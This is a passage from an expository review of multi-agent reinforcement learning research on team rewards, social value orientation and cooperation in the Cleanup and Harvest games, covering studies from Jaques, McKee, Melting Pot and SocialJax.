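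Discarding such runs makes sense for selfish agents, because a selfish agent that collects no apples has failed at its task. Under a shared reward, it may have learned to stay out of the way. When η is 0.85, an agent that would otherwise eat 100 apples earns a higher training reward by staying out if the other four then collect at least 118 more between them. Harvesting gently might be better still, but idling would be better than stripping the patches. Removing every group in which an agent collects nothing treats this behaviour as a failure to learn, and so may remove runs in which the shared reward worked as intended.

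The rule also applied only to Harvest. In Cleanup, it would have removed almost every run with shared reward that scored above 20.

As an alternative, Jaques and colleagues multiplied each group's collective return by its equality score. This keeps all the runs but gives unequal ones less credit. If some agents earn equal amounts and the rest earn nothing, the equality score is the fraction of agents that earned something. A Harvest group of five with returns of (200, 200, 200, 200, 0) collects 800 apples and scores 640. A group in which all five agents earn 140 collects 700 apples and scores 700, so it ranks higher despite collecting fewer apples.

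With five agents and no negative returns, multiplying by equality is the same as counting each agent's apples at a different rate according to its rank:

| Agent's rank by return | Value of each apple |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.8 |
| Second lowest | 1.4 |
| Middle | 1.0 |
| Second highest | 0.6 |
| Highest | 0.2 |

An agent that earns nothing therefore lowers its group's score, but the group can still outscore one with equal earnings. Four equal earners and one agent with nothing beat five equal earners if their total is more than 25% higher. With three equal earners and two agents with nothing, the total has to be more than two-thirds higher. If the selfish Cleanup groups had divided their 89 points equally, a group with three equal earners would need at least 149 points to score higher.

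Agents trained with the influence reward still scored higher than their baselines on this measure. Jaques and colleagues gave no equality-weighted score for the groups trained on shared reward, so it is unknown whether those groups' larger totals made up for the inequality. The weighting also does not distinguish between agents with no apples that were cleaning, idling on purpose or had failed to learn.

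### Seeing the other agents' rewards

Calculating each agent's shared reward requires the rewards of the other four at every step of training. This is easy in a simulation, where one program records all the rewards. After training, the agents can act without this information because their policies depend only on what they observe.

Outside a simulation, agents may not have access to each other's rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, give the example of self-driving vehicles from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Jaques and colleagues proposed their influence reward partly to avoid this problem. In one version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and estimated its influence from those predictions, without access to their rewards. Groups of these agents scored 392 in Cleanup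 and 588 in Harvest, more than the selfish groups in both games.

Mohamed and colleagues instead had each agent learn to predict its own reward and then apply that prediction to what it saw happen to the others. An agent that gets a point for eating an apple can assume that its neighbours do too. This works best when all agents are rewarded for the same things, and the agents still need each other's observations and actions during training. In Cleanup, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards had the highest collective return, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent.

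## Populations of altruists and mixed populations: McKee and colleagues, 2020

Jaques and colleagues found that agents trained on shared reward left some group members with no apples, but they did not establish why. McKee and colleagues offered an explanation in 2020. They trained populations made up entirely of altruistic agents and found that a minority got most of the apples, whereas some populations with varied preferences shared them far more evenly. But the altruists were not trained on a team reward, so the results apply only partly to team reward.

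### Social value orientation

In psychology, social value orientation describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. Researchers express it as an angle, from 0° for someone who cares only about their own share to 90° for someone who cares only about what others get. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) lists angles between about 22° and 57° as prosocial and higher angles as altruistic.

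The idea draws on interdependence theory, which holds that people playing a game first adjust its payoffs to fit their own preferences, then respond to the adjusted payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who counts only the partner's payoff does best by cooperating, even though the game's original payoffs favor defection.

To build such a preference into a learning agent, McKee and colleagues first defined an angle for the division of rewards that the agent observes:

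θᵢ = arctan( r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ ).

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward and r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other four, both smoothed over recent time steps. The angle is 0° if only the agent gets a reward, 45° if its reward equals the others' average, about 72° if the others average three times as much, and 90° if only the others get a reward.

Each agent also has a fixed target angle, θ*. Training maximises

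Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ* − θᵢ|,

where the first term is the reward the agent has just earned and w sets the size of the penalty. The agent still gets a point for every apple it eats, but it loses reward when the observed angle differs from its target.

### How this differs from a team reward

The angle depends only on the ratio between the agent's earnings and everyone else's, so it stays the same if all five agents double their harvest. An agent with a target of 45° therefore incurs no penalty when shares are equal, and if it is behind, its penalty grows when another agent eats. A 90° agent that has eaten nothing incurs no penalty once the others have eaten something, so another 50 apples for them would add nothing to its reward. A team-reward learner would gain 50 points from those apples, and would gain the same if it ate them itself, whereas the 90° agent is penalised for eating.

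Even the 0° agents differ from ordinary selfish learners. They reach their target angle only if the others earn nothing, so when everyone earns the same they are 45° away from it. Because they are penalized for this gap, they benefit when the others do badly. McKee and colleagues report that the 0° agents' training curves closely resembled those of selfish agents in earlier studies, but the penalty could still have lowered the baseline.

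Later papers mostly use a simpler version. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, a 2022 paper, replaced the penalty with a weighted sum:

Uᵢ = rᵢ cos θ* + r̄₋ᵢ sin θ*.

Mohamed and colleagues also use a weighted sum. In a group of five, this formula makes another agent's apple worth tan θ* / 4 times as much to an agent as its own. That ratio is a quarter at 45° and reaches one, as under a team reward, at about 76°. At 90°, the agent's own apples are worth nothing to it. So even in this version, neither a 45° agent nor a 90° agent maximises the summed reward.

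The 2020 experiment can show what happens when every agent has the same strong preference for others to benefit, but not how much a team reward would have raised the collective return. The inequality in the experiment may also be greater than a team reward would cause, because a 90° agent, unlike a team-reward learner, has a reason to avoid eating.

### Thirty agents, five at a time

In earlier experiments, the same five agents usually trained together throughout. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30, running 100 episodes in parallel, and drew five agents at random for each episode, so an agent could not rely on a particular partner to always clean. All agents could fire the fining beam and learned with A2C, an algorithm closely related to the A3C used in 2018.

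For each game, the researchers trained 12 uniform populations, in which all 30 agents had the same target. Four populations had a target of 0°, four had 45° and four had 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations per game, drawing each agent's target from a bell curve. They used five means, from 15° to 75°, and four standard deviations, from 5.6° to 11.3°, and trained four populations for each combination. Most agents in a population with a mean of 75° were therefore still strongly altruistic. With a standard deviation of 7.5°, about two-thirds of them would have targets between 67.5° and 82.5°.

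The researchers chose a separate penalty weight for each game, 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. For each game, they tested several values on smaller populations of 90° agents, kept the one with the highest collective return, and used it for every population. This gives the uniform altruists an advantage on collective return, because the researchers did not tune the weight for the other populations.

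### More apples, in fewer hands

The table gives the average results after training, with standard deviations across populations in brackets.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (102) | 0.90 | −10 (12) | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (52) | 0.97 | 1 (2) | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1553 (248) | 0.29 | 564 (235) | 0.41 |
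| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (236) | 0.95 | 6 (7) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (122) | 0.91 | 319 (335) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1168 (233) | 0.76 | 1939 (561) | 0.87 |

These returns appear to sum the average returns of all 30 agents, because the paper's median returns would be impossibly low if the totals covered only five agents. If so, dividing by six gives the return of a typical five-agent group. Groups of uniform altruists collected about 259 apples in HarvestPatch and 94 in Cleanup, while groups from the 75° mixed populations collected about 195 in HarvestPatch and 323 in Cleanup.

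Among the uniform populations, the altruists collected by far the most in both games. The 45° agents did little better than the 0° agents in HarvestPatch and collected almost nothing in Cleanup. Equal shares, however small, satisfy a 45° agent, so its preference gives it little reason to clean the river.

The altruists' apples were divided very unequally. A population of 30 would score 0.29 on equality if about 9 agents shared all the apples equally, and 0.41 if about 12 did. The mixed populations with a mean of 75° were much more equal in both games. In HarvestPatch this equality came with a return about 25% lower than the altruists', but in Cleanup the mixed populations collected more than three times as much as the altruists.

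Weighting return by equality, as Jaques and colleagues did, puts the 75° mixed populations ahead in HarvestPatch as well, by about 890 to 450. The low equality scores of the 0° and 45° populations in Cleanup mean little, because there were hardly any apples to divide.

### Why identical altruists might specialise

In a population of altruists, every agent wants the others to have the apples, but somebody has to eat them for anyone to benefit. McKee and colleagues argue that most agents do the work and leave the apples alone, as they prefer, while a few act against their preference and eat. The paper describes this as a variant of the lazy-agent problem in which agents earn reward mainly from apples or mainly from satisfying their preference, and rarely from both.

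The penalty formula makes this split attractive. Suppose some members of a group of five eat equal amounts and the rest eat nothing. Adding up the five agents' distances from their targets gives:

| Agents that eat | All targets 45° | All targets 75° | All targets 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225° | 135° | 90° |
| 2 | 197° | 167° | 152° |
| 3 | 145° | 175° | 190° |
| 4 | 78° | 168° | 213° |
| 5 | 0° | 150° | 225° |

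The agents' total deviation from their targets is smallest when all five eat if the target is 45°, and when only one eats if it is 90°. Learning does not minimise this total, because each agent responds to its own reward, which also includes a point per apple. But the split between one eater and four non-eaters can also be stable for individual altruists. Those that eat nothing are on target. The lone eater is 90° off target however much it eats, so another apple adds a point without increasing its penalty.

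Wei and colleagues tested an actual team reward, the average of both agents' rewards, in groups of two. In Cleanup, one agent cleaned and the other ate in all ten runs. Selfish pairs did the same in all ten of theirs, so the team reward did not create the specialization. Compared with selfish pairs, the team reward lowered equality from 0.34 to 0.06 and raised the collective return from about 120 to 180. Those figures come from the version in which the cleaning beam fails half the time, but the roles also split in every run with a reliable beam.

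In the harder version, pairs trained to value both the partner's reward and an equal division collected about 310 apples, more than pairs that specialized, and both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten. When Wei and colleagues lowered the value these agents placed on their own reward, the agents cleaned more and shared the work more evenly. But once the agents placed almost no value on their own reward, equality and the sharing of work both collapsed, which fits McKee and colleagues' account of pure altruists.

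In Harvest, by contrast, the same team reward left equality at 0.88, with a collective return of 580 against 490 for selfish pairs. Wei and colleagues ran this comparison with only one random seed, and two agents may behave differently from five. Still, Harvest requires no unrewarded work, and agents trained on a team reward are not averse to eating. The extreme inequality among altruists in HarvestPatch may therefore come from their aversion to eating, and a team reward would not necessarily reproduce it.

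### Whether fixed roles are a failure

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, regard a stable division of labour as a promising solution to games like Cleanup. In their method, agents learn to pass part of their reward to others during training, so those who eat can compensate those who clean. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven small language models trained to play Cleanup without role labels also split into roles: three eaters with about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaners with none, and one helper that barely moved.

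McKee and colleagues count it as a weakness that their specialists kept to one role whoever they were playing with. This may do no harm in a fixed group, but it wastes effort in groups drawn at random. If 18 of the 30 agents only cleaned and 12 only picked apples, nearly a third of random groups of five would contain four or five cleaners, leaving at most one agent to pick apples. About 7% would have no cleaner or only one. An agent that could switch between the river and the orchard would avoid both problems, and the lack of such flexibility may partly explain why the uniform altruists did relatively badly in Cleanup.

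### How varied preferences could help

The agents in a mixed population already differ, so they do not need to break a symmetry. Agents with lower targets can eat more and those with higher targets can do more of the work, which brings both closer to the division they prefer. Each agent also meets a wider range of partners during training, which should favour a policy that works in many groups.

McKee and colleagues looked for such differences in one successful mixed population per game, each with a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. They recorded 100 episodes. In Cleanup, each additional 10° in an agent's target was associated with about 17 more units of pollution cleaned per episode. Agents with higher targets also tended to leave for the river while more apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch and kept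 further away from other agents, which reduced the pressure on any one patch.

Mixed populations therefore also had a division of labour, but a gradual one. The agents that cleaned most must still have earned a fair number of apples, since equality in Cleanup averaged 0.87. They also unavoidably fell short of their target angles, because when returns are nearly equal, every agent's angle is close to 45°, whatever its target.

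### Was it the variety?

The experiment does not separate the effect of varied preferences from the effect of a lower average target, because McKee and colleagues never trained a uniform population at 75°. The table of distances suggests that such agents would be much less inclined to split than pure altruists. A group of 75° agents is a combined 135° off target when only one agent eats and 150° off when all share equally. For 90° agents, the figures are 90° and 225°. Lowering every target from 90° to 75° might therefore have removed much of the inequality, even without varied preferences.

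The mixed and uniform populations can be matched only at 45°. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations had an average collective return of 764 and the uniform ones 666, with almost the same equality, but the mixed populations' results varied by far more than the difference between these averages. In Cleanup, both kinds collected practically nothing. The Cleanup result shows that variety is not sufficient when agents have too little altruism to clean, but it doesn't show whether variety helps when they have enough.

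Among the mixed populations, those with a wider spread of targets had a slightly higher median return in HarvestPatch, mainly when the mean target was high. The effect was not statistically significant in Cleanup (p = 0.30), the game with the larger improvement.

A follow-up study by McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, separated varied behaviour from varied preferences. It estimated how likely two agents from the same population were to choose different actions in the same situation. In HarvestPatch, this probability was 0.37 for populations with targets of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and 0.30 for populations in which every agent had a target of 45°. Among agents without any target, enlarging the population from one to eight raised the probability from 0 to 0.49 but did not significantly change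 returns, so more varied behaviour alone did not make selfish agents better at sharing the apples.

Practice with varied partners does not always produce flexible agents. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained a selfish agent against partners with different targets. In games resembling the stag hunt and Chicken, the agent learned to adjust to its partner, which could help it with unfamiliar ones. In a game built on the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned a single policy for all partners and did poorly with new ones.

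### The median return and what it misses

Collective return does not show the inequality among altruists, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median return within each population. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones (p < 0.001). In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 for mixed populations and 4.2 for uniform ones (p = 0.020). Both comparisons used Welch's t-test, which does not assume that the two groups are equally spread out.

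These tests pool all 80 mixed populations and all 12 uniform ones. A third of the uniform populations had a target of 0°, while no mixed population had a mean below 15°. Only the uniform populations included pure altruists. The difference in medians therefore cannot be attributed to variety alone.

The paper gives no separate median for the altruists, but it can be roughly estimated from the other figures. In HarvestPatch, returns within the 0° and 45° populations were so equal that their medians must have been close to their average returns per agent, about 20 and 22. The medians of all uniform populations average 15.8, so the altruists' median has to be around 6, compared with a mean of 52. The median shows clearly that most of the altruists had very little.

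The same calculation for Cleanup gives a median of about 13 and a mean of 19, so the typical altruist there ate some apples, at least in some of the four populations. Inequality was still considerable, but a strict division between a few agents who eat and many who get nothing describes HarvestPatch better than Cleanup.

A median depends only on the returns in the middle of the ranking, which is why it was 100 in the earlier example of (100, 100, 100, 0, 0). In a population of 30, up to 14 agents can earn nothing and the median will still be 100 if the rest earn 100 each.

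This is a serious weakness of the median in Cleanup, where a successful group may need only a minority of its members at the river. If the two main cleaners in the successful groups of 2018 had eaten nothing, the median would have reflected only what the eaters earned. Among the seven language models, with three eaters and three cleaners, the median is whatever the near-stationary helper ate, assuming it ate less than the eaters. The lowest return, which Mohamed and colleagues report alongside the total, is zero if even one cleaner eats nothing.

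## Team reward on four maps and among strangers: Melting Pot, 2021

McKee and colleagues drew each group of five at random from a single population that had trained together. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) instead tested agents with partners they had not encountered in training. Melting Pot contains 21 multi-agent games, including Cleanup and the Open, Closed and Partnership maps of Harvest. The researchers used three learning algorithms and trained agents on either their own rewards or a team reward. With all three algorithms, the team reward raised returns during training in Cleanup and Harvest Open but lowered them in Harvest Closed.

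### How the tests work

Leibo and colleagues trained one agent per player position, seven in Cleanup and sixteen in Harvest. All of them played in every training episode, so each agent always had the same partners. Training lasted a billion steps per agent. The Harvest maps had the same slow regrowth rates as *SocialJax*. In Cleanup, a hit from the beam removed an agent for 50 steps but carried no reward penalty, so returns there are apple counts.

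One of the three algorithms was A3C, which Jaques and colleagues had also used. V-MPO was a newer general-purpose algorithm that had achieved some of the best results of the time on single-agent tasks. OPRE was designed for games with several agents and could switch among 16 learned ways of behaving. With each algorithm, the researchers trained one group on individual reward and another on the mean of all players' rewards.

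A test puts some of these agents in a game with bots that the researchers prepared separately to behave in a particular way, such as eating apples without ever cleaning. The tested agents no longer learn, and their score is their own average return, excluding what the bots earn. Leibo and colleagues call a test resident mode when the tested agents are the majority and visitor mode when they are a minority. Another test has no bots and fills every seat with copies of a single agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

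When a test needs several trained agents, Melting Pot draws each one independently from the group. The same agent can therefore fill two places while another fills none, and a group that relies on one cleaner may have to play without it. Leibo and colleagues chose this rule to favour agents that can take on whatever role is missing.

The researchers ran each combination of map, algorithm and reward only once and used published settings without tuning them. Small differences between scores therefore mean little, but several of the differences below are large and appear with all three algorithms.

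### Scores with familiar partners

The table gives the per-capita return of each group with its training partners.

| Map | Trained on | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Own reward | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Cleanup | Team reward | 36.9 | 72.8 | 188.6 | |
| Harvest Open | Own reward | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 30.0 |
| Harvest Open | Team reward | 51.2 | 64.0 | 65.7 | |
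| Harvest Closed | Own reward | 50.6 | 52.9 | 99.4 | 0.3 |
| Harvest Closed | Team reward | 16.8 | 27.6 | 26.1 | |
| Harvest Partnership | Own reward | 19.5 | 19.0 | 21.1 | 0.2 |
| Harvest Partnership | Team reward | 20.1 | 39.5 | 45.3 | |

In Cleanup, selfish learners got nothing with any algorithm, so the gain from team reward can't be expressed as a multiple. The gain depended heavily on the algorithm. With team reward, V-MPO agents collected about 1,320 apples per episode as a group, five times as many as A3C agents. V-MPO was also the only one of the three algorithms with PopArt, a component that rescales the learning signal to suit the size of the rewards. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) wrote that PopArt probably explained V-MPO's lead across the whole collection. It may have mattered particularly for team reward, because averaging rewards across the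 group makes each apple worth only a seventh of a point in Cleanup and a sixteenth in Harvest.

In Harvest Open, the three groups of sixteen selfish agents each collected between 258 and 261 apples, about half as much as agents moving at random. Such similar totals suggest that all three groups stripped the map quickly and ate little beyond the initial stock. Team-reward learners collected three to four times as much as selfish learners, but only about twice as much as random agents. Much of the apparent gain from team reward therefore comes from how badly selfish learners did on this map.

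### Rooms that one agent can defend

On Harvest Closed, selfish learners collected two to four times as many apples as team-reward learners. The map has rooms with a single entrance, and an agent inside one can fire at anyone coming down the corridor. This gives a selfish agent the same reason to spare apples as in Pérolat and colleagues' territory experiments. Leibo and colleagues say the walls turn one hard multi-agent problem into several easier single-agent problems.

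This explains why selfish learners did well, but not why team-reward learners did badly. The best policy under a team reward can't be worse than the one the selfish learners found. If the V-MPO team-reward learners had behaved like their selfish counterparts, each would have received a reward of 99.4 per episode instead of 26.1. They failed to learn a policy that their own reward favored.

Leibo and colleagues give credit assignment and lazy agents as general reasons for poor results under a team reward. Both are plausible here. An agent that defends a room and harvests it gently receives only a sixteenth of the benefit in its training signal, mixed with the effects of the other fifteen agents' actions. The apples are also hard to reach. Random agents collected 30 apples each in Harvest Open but only 0.3 in Harvest Closed, so at the start of training an agent rarely receives the reward it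 needs to learn from. The experiment doesn't show how much each difficulty contributed.

Harvest Partnership, which gives each room a second entrance, helps to isolate the effect of defensible territory. An agent there needs a partner to guard the second entrance and relies on that partner not to overharvest. Compared with the Closed map, selfish returns fell to about 20 with every algorithm, while team-reward returns rose. For V-MPO, the selfish score fell by 78 points and the team-reward score rose by 19. With all three algorithms, at least 74% of the change in the gap between selfish and team-reward learners came from the drop in the selfish score.

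The layout alone does not seem to explain the result on the Closed map, since Guo and colleagues later found the opposite on a similar map in *SocialJax*. The selfish agents' high score may also hide a lot of inequality. The V-MPO group collected about 1,590 apples, and its per-capita return would be 99.4 even if four agents had eaten about 398 each and the other twelve none. Agapiou and colleagues note that agents could in principle take turns in the rooms and collect just as much. They had never seen agents learn this on their own, and doing so would not raise the Melting Pot score, which ignores how the apples are divided.

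### Greedy strangers in Harvest

Two of the tests on Harvest Open add bots that fire their beams often and eat apples without leaving enough to regrow. In one, fourteen trained agents play with two bots, and in the other, ten play with six. The table shows how much more each team-reward learner collected than a selfish learner trained with the same algorithm.

| Partners on Harvest Open | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
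|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners only | +35.1 | +47.8 | +49.4 |
| Two greedy bots | +0.3 | +7.6 | +8.3 |
| Six greedy bots | −11.2 | −6.3 | −2.5 |

Two bots among sixteen players removed most of the gain from team reward, and six reversed it. Selfish learners' scores hardly changed, staying between 15.9 and 16.7 in both tests. The selfish groups already stripped the map on their own, so greedy bots could do little further damage, whereas the team-reward groups had kept apples growing that the bots could deplete.

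According to Leibo and colleagues, the solution is to harvest gently and fire at the bots whenever they come too close to a patch. The team-reward learners probably had little opportunity to learn this, because all their training partners shared their reward, and temporarily removing one would usually have lost the group a useful harvester. The researchers saw a similar weakness in other games, where agents trained on a team reward had learned only to cooperate and were therefore easy to exploit.

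Part of the drop occurs because the test counts only apples eaten by the trained agents. An apple left for a bot adds nothing to the score, whereas in training an apple left for a partner earned the full team reward. Leibo and colleagues measured the bots' returns across the collection and found that bots did better on average alongside team-reward learners than alongside selfish ones. They left out tests in which the trained agents were the majority, including both tests on Harvest Open, so it is unclear how many of the apples lost there went to the bots and how many never grew.

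On the Closed map, selfish learners stayed ahead of team-reward learners in all three tests with every algorithm. They could still hold a room when heavily outnumbered. In groups of four among twelve bots, selfish V-MPO agents collected 81.2 apples each, compared with 4.7 for team-reward agents.

The results on the Partnership map are harder to explain. For some of its tests, the researchers trained bots to be good partners by penalising them for crossing an invisible line down the middle of a room, so each bot learned to guard a single entrance and pick apples only on its own side. When four team-reward learners joined twelve of these bots, they collected between 0.9 and 4.6 apples each, while selfish learners collected between 17.3 and 35.1. But when fourteen V-MPO team-reward learners joined two greedy bots, they collected 49.5 each, twice as much as selfish learners. Perhaps the good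 partners claimed the rooms first and kept out newcomers that didn't fight for a place, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

The three Harvest maps had eleven tests with bots. Each test covered three algorithms, which makes 33 comparisons, and team-reward learners scored higher in nine of them. With familiar partners, they had scored higher in six of nine comparisons.

### Free riders in Cleanup

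The advantage of team reward was much more consistent in Cleanup, where team-reward learners scored higher in 18 of 21 comparisons. All three exceptions involved OPRE agents in tests where they were the minority.

In one test, four trained agents play with three bots that only eat, so the trained agents have to do all the cleaning and compete with the bots for the apples. Selfish learners again scored zero with every algorithm. Team-reward learners scored 3.5 with A3C, 18.7 with OPRE and 28.4 with V-MPO. Leibo and colleagues also trained selfish A3C agents directly in this test, so that they could adapt to the free riders, but these agents scored zero too.

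A score of 28.4 is still 85% below what the V-MPO agents collected in training. The free riders took some of the apples, but the random draw of agents may have lowered the score as much. Leibo and colleagues note that one agent can't keep the river clean enough for apples to grow quickly, and that two cleaners are usually the most efficient number. If two of the seven agents in a trained group were cleaners and the other five only ate, four independent draws would fill no seats with cleaners 26% of the time, and fewer than two seats 68% of the time. Many episodes would then produce few apples even without free riders.

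Another test uses the opposite kind of bots, four altruists that clean and rarely eat, so the three trained agents should simply eat. The selfish learners, which had collected nothing in training, scored 91.5 with A3C, 280.5 with V-MPO and 330.6 with OPRE. Team-reward learners scored between 290.7 and 380.3. Selfish learners can use an orchard that others maintain, although the A3C agents barely beat random play, which scored 69.1. The selfish learners had hardly ever seen an apple during training, so some of the team-reward learners' advantage in tests with helpful bots may come from practice at picking apples. The test with free riders is better evidence that team-reward learners also clean when nobody else will.

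Agents trained directly with the altruists scored 722.6, about twice as much as the team-reward learners, who may have kept cleaning the river when their help was no longer needed. The scores don't show how these learners spent their time.

A third kind of bot cleans as long as at least one other player does. When one of these bots joined six V-MPO team-reward learners, the learners' per-capita return rose to 250.5, well above their training score. They had gained another part-time cleaner, whose low earnings did not count towards their average. Selfish V-MPO agents scored 65.8 in the same test.

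Strangers may have reduced the advantage of team reward less in Cleanup because the two games have different rules. A greedy newcomer in Harvest can destroy a patch, whereas a free rider in Cleanup takes some of the apples, but more keep growing as long as enough agents clean. Selfish agents also do much worse in Cleanup, where even a group that cleans poorly can beat their score of zero.

### One agent in every seat

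The test with copies gives some evidence of whether agents have specialized, because a policy that works only alongside agents with other roles should do badly when every player uses it. The researchers draw an agent at random from the trained group, run the game with copies of it and average the results over many draws. The table compares each team-reward group's per-capita return in training with its return in this test.

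| Map | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 36.9 → 20.9 | 72.8 → 16.7 | 188.6 → 13.5 |
| Harvest Open | 51.2 → 51.1 | 64.0 → 43.7 | 65.7 → 65.9 |
| Harvest Closed | 16.8 → 5.8 | 27.6 → 17.3 | 26.1 → 8.9 |
| Harvest Partnership | 20.1 → 6.4 | 39.5 → 10.9 | 45.3 → 12.6 |

In Cleanup, the V-MPO agents lost 93% of their return, the OPRE agents 77% and the A3C agents 43%. The ranking of the algorithms also reversed, with the best group in training becoming the worst. This is probably because the V-MPO agents had divided the work most strictly. Seven copies of a dedicated cleaner would leave the apples uneaten, and seven copies of a dedicated eater would have no apples because none of them would clean the river.

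The average of 13.5 could mean that every V-MPO agent was slightly flexible, or that copies of one agent collected 94.5 apples each and copies of the other six collected none.

A low score in this test can have other causes. Seven copies of an agent that can do both jobs may all leave the orchard at once when the river gets dirty, then all return together. Copies of a lazy agent would also collect nothing. The test therefore shows that a group depended on differences between its members, but it doesn't identify which members cleaned, which ate and which did neither.

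In Harvest Open, by contrast, the A3C and V-MPO groups did as well with copies as they had in training. If some members of a group had never eaten, copies of them would probably have collected little or nothing and pulled the average down. So the gains from team reward on this map probably did not depend on a few agents eating while others stayed out of the way. Wei and colleagues likewise found that pairs trained on a team reward shared the apples fairly evenly in Harvest. Melting Pot doesn't report a measure of equality among the trained agents, which would have settled the question.

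On Harvest Partnership, the team-reward learners lost around 70% of their return, even though Harvest, unlike Cleanup, doesn't require anyone to clean a river. Some agents may have specialised in guarding entrances. Others may have contributed nothing, since a group of sixteen can do reasonably well with a few such members.

Selfish agents can also become specialists. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, another game in the collection, agents carry molecules to keep two food-producing reactions running. OPRE agents trained on their own rewards collected 237.9 each in training, but only 1.5 each when copies of one agent filled every player position. A selfish agent can specialize in this game because its narrow role earns it reward, whereas a full-time cleaner in Cleanup earns nothing for itself.

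### Cooperating without being exploited

Across the whole collection, team-reward learners did worse in the tests than selfish learners. Leibo and colleagues concluded that successful agents would need to be selfish or cooperative depending on the situation. An agent that always cleans is useful among free riders but wastes its time among altruists, and an agent that always leaves the last apple does well among careful harvesters but badly among greedy ones.

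Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with more than 250 tests and three training runs for each combination. They also used PopArt with all three algorithms. Team-reward learners again did worse overall, but they did better on average in the tests for Cleanup, Harvest Open and Harvest Partnership. The Harvest results were more favourable to team reward than in 2021, but the two versions are not directly comparable because the two new Harvest Open tests each had only seven players, two of them bots. In one test, the bots never fired their beams, which should have made it easier for the trained agents to protect the apples.

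*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that invited other researchers to submit agents for Cleanup and three other games. The agents were meant to cooperate without being too easy to exploit. The organisers evaluated entries from 23 teams in 51 tests that the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best of the 2022 baselines. The organisers expected that in Cleanup, agents that split their time between cleaning and eating would be more reliable than specialists.

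The winning entry relied on hand-written rules for each game. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes such rules from a team called Marlshmallows. In Cleanup, the team's agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest go to pick apples. A cleaner leaves for the orchard if it has seen no pollution for 20 steps or if it sees enough other players in the river (two for the first cleaner, three for the second). It returns to cleaning after three steps in the orchard without seeing an apple.

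These rules divide labour without permanent specialists. Every agent runs the same program, and its role depends on where it stands at step 35, so it doesn't matter which copy fills which seat. The cleaners can also take advantage of strangers who clean and make up for strangers who don't. But agents that become eaters never change roles, so the apples may still be divided very unequally within an episode.

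Another team in the top six kept a form of team training but changed the partners. It used a method that splits the group's expected return into a contribution from each agent, to help with credit assignment. The team found that agents trained only with one another had no experience of competition, so it added a selfish player to the training games in Cleanup, along with penalties for standing around in open spaces, empty orchards or clean parts of the river. The team reported that training with such players improved its agents' performance, but gave no separate figure for their effect in Cleanup. This training directly addresses the weakness that the greedy bots exposed in 2021, since the agents have to earn a return with a free rider present.

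The contest score could also reward agents for exploiting strangers. In one Cleanup test, the bots started cleaning once a trained agent did. The trained agents lined up to recognise one another, cleaned until the bots joined in, and then spent the rest of their time eating. This raised the score, which measured only the trained agents' average. A team reward covering everyone in the game would have counted the bots' apples equally.

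Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined whether the best contest entries were really the most cooperative. They used labels that described which social abilities each test required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following an established convention. For each entry, they estimated its probability θⱼ of having each of seven abilities, and a general success rate ρ for when an ability was not needed. Their model of the expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

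Λ = Πⱼ [ (1 − δⱼ)ρ + δⱼθⱼ ],

where δⱼ is 1 if the test requires ability j and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a test requires two abilities, which an entry has with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and its general success rate is 0.95. The expected score is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.31. Because the model multiplies the factors, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another.

The high-scoring entries differed from the others mainly in their high general success rates, so they did especially well on tests that required none of the listed abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suspect that leading teams gained much of their advantage in tests where cooperation brought little extra reward. The evidence is limited because some abilities were needed in only a few tests and several labels overlapped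 completely. The analysis also pooled all four games, so it can't show whether the best Cleanup agents were good cooperators or merely efficient at collecting apples.

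## How much sharing gives the highest return: SocialJax, 2025–2026

The agents in Melting Pot learned from either their own rewards or the team's. Jaques and colleagues had tried intermediate weights, but they varied other settings at the same time. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues trained groups at five levels of sharing. On the open Harvest map, the group's total return kept rising as sharing increased, up to a full team reward. In Cleanup, it peaked when a partner's apple counted half as much as an agent's own, and groups trained on a full team reward collected about 45% fewer apples than at that peak.

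### Individual and common reward

*SocialJax* runs thousands of copies of a game in parallel on a graphics processor. Training is at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot, which makes it practical to repeat a run at several levels of sharing. Seven agents play in Cleanup and on each of the three Harvest maps, and each agent sees an 11-by-11 window of the grid.

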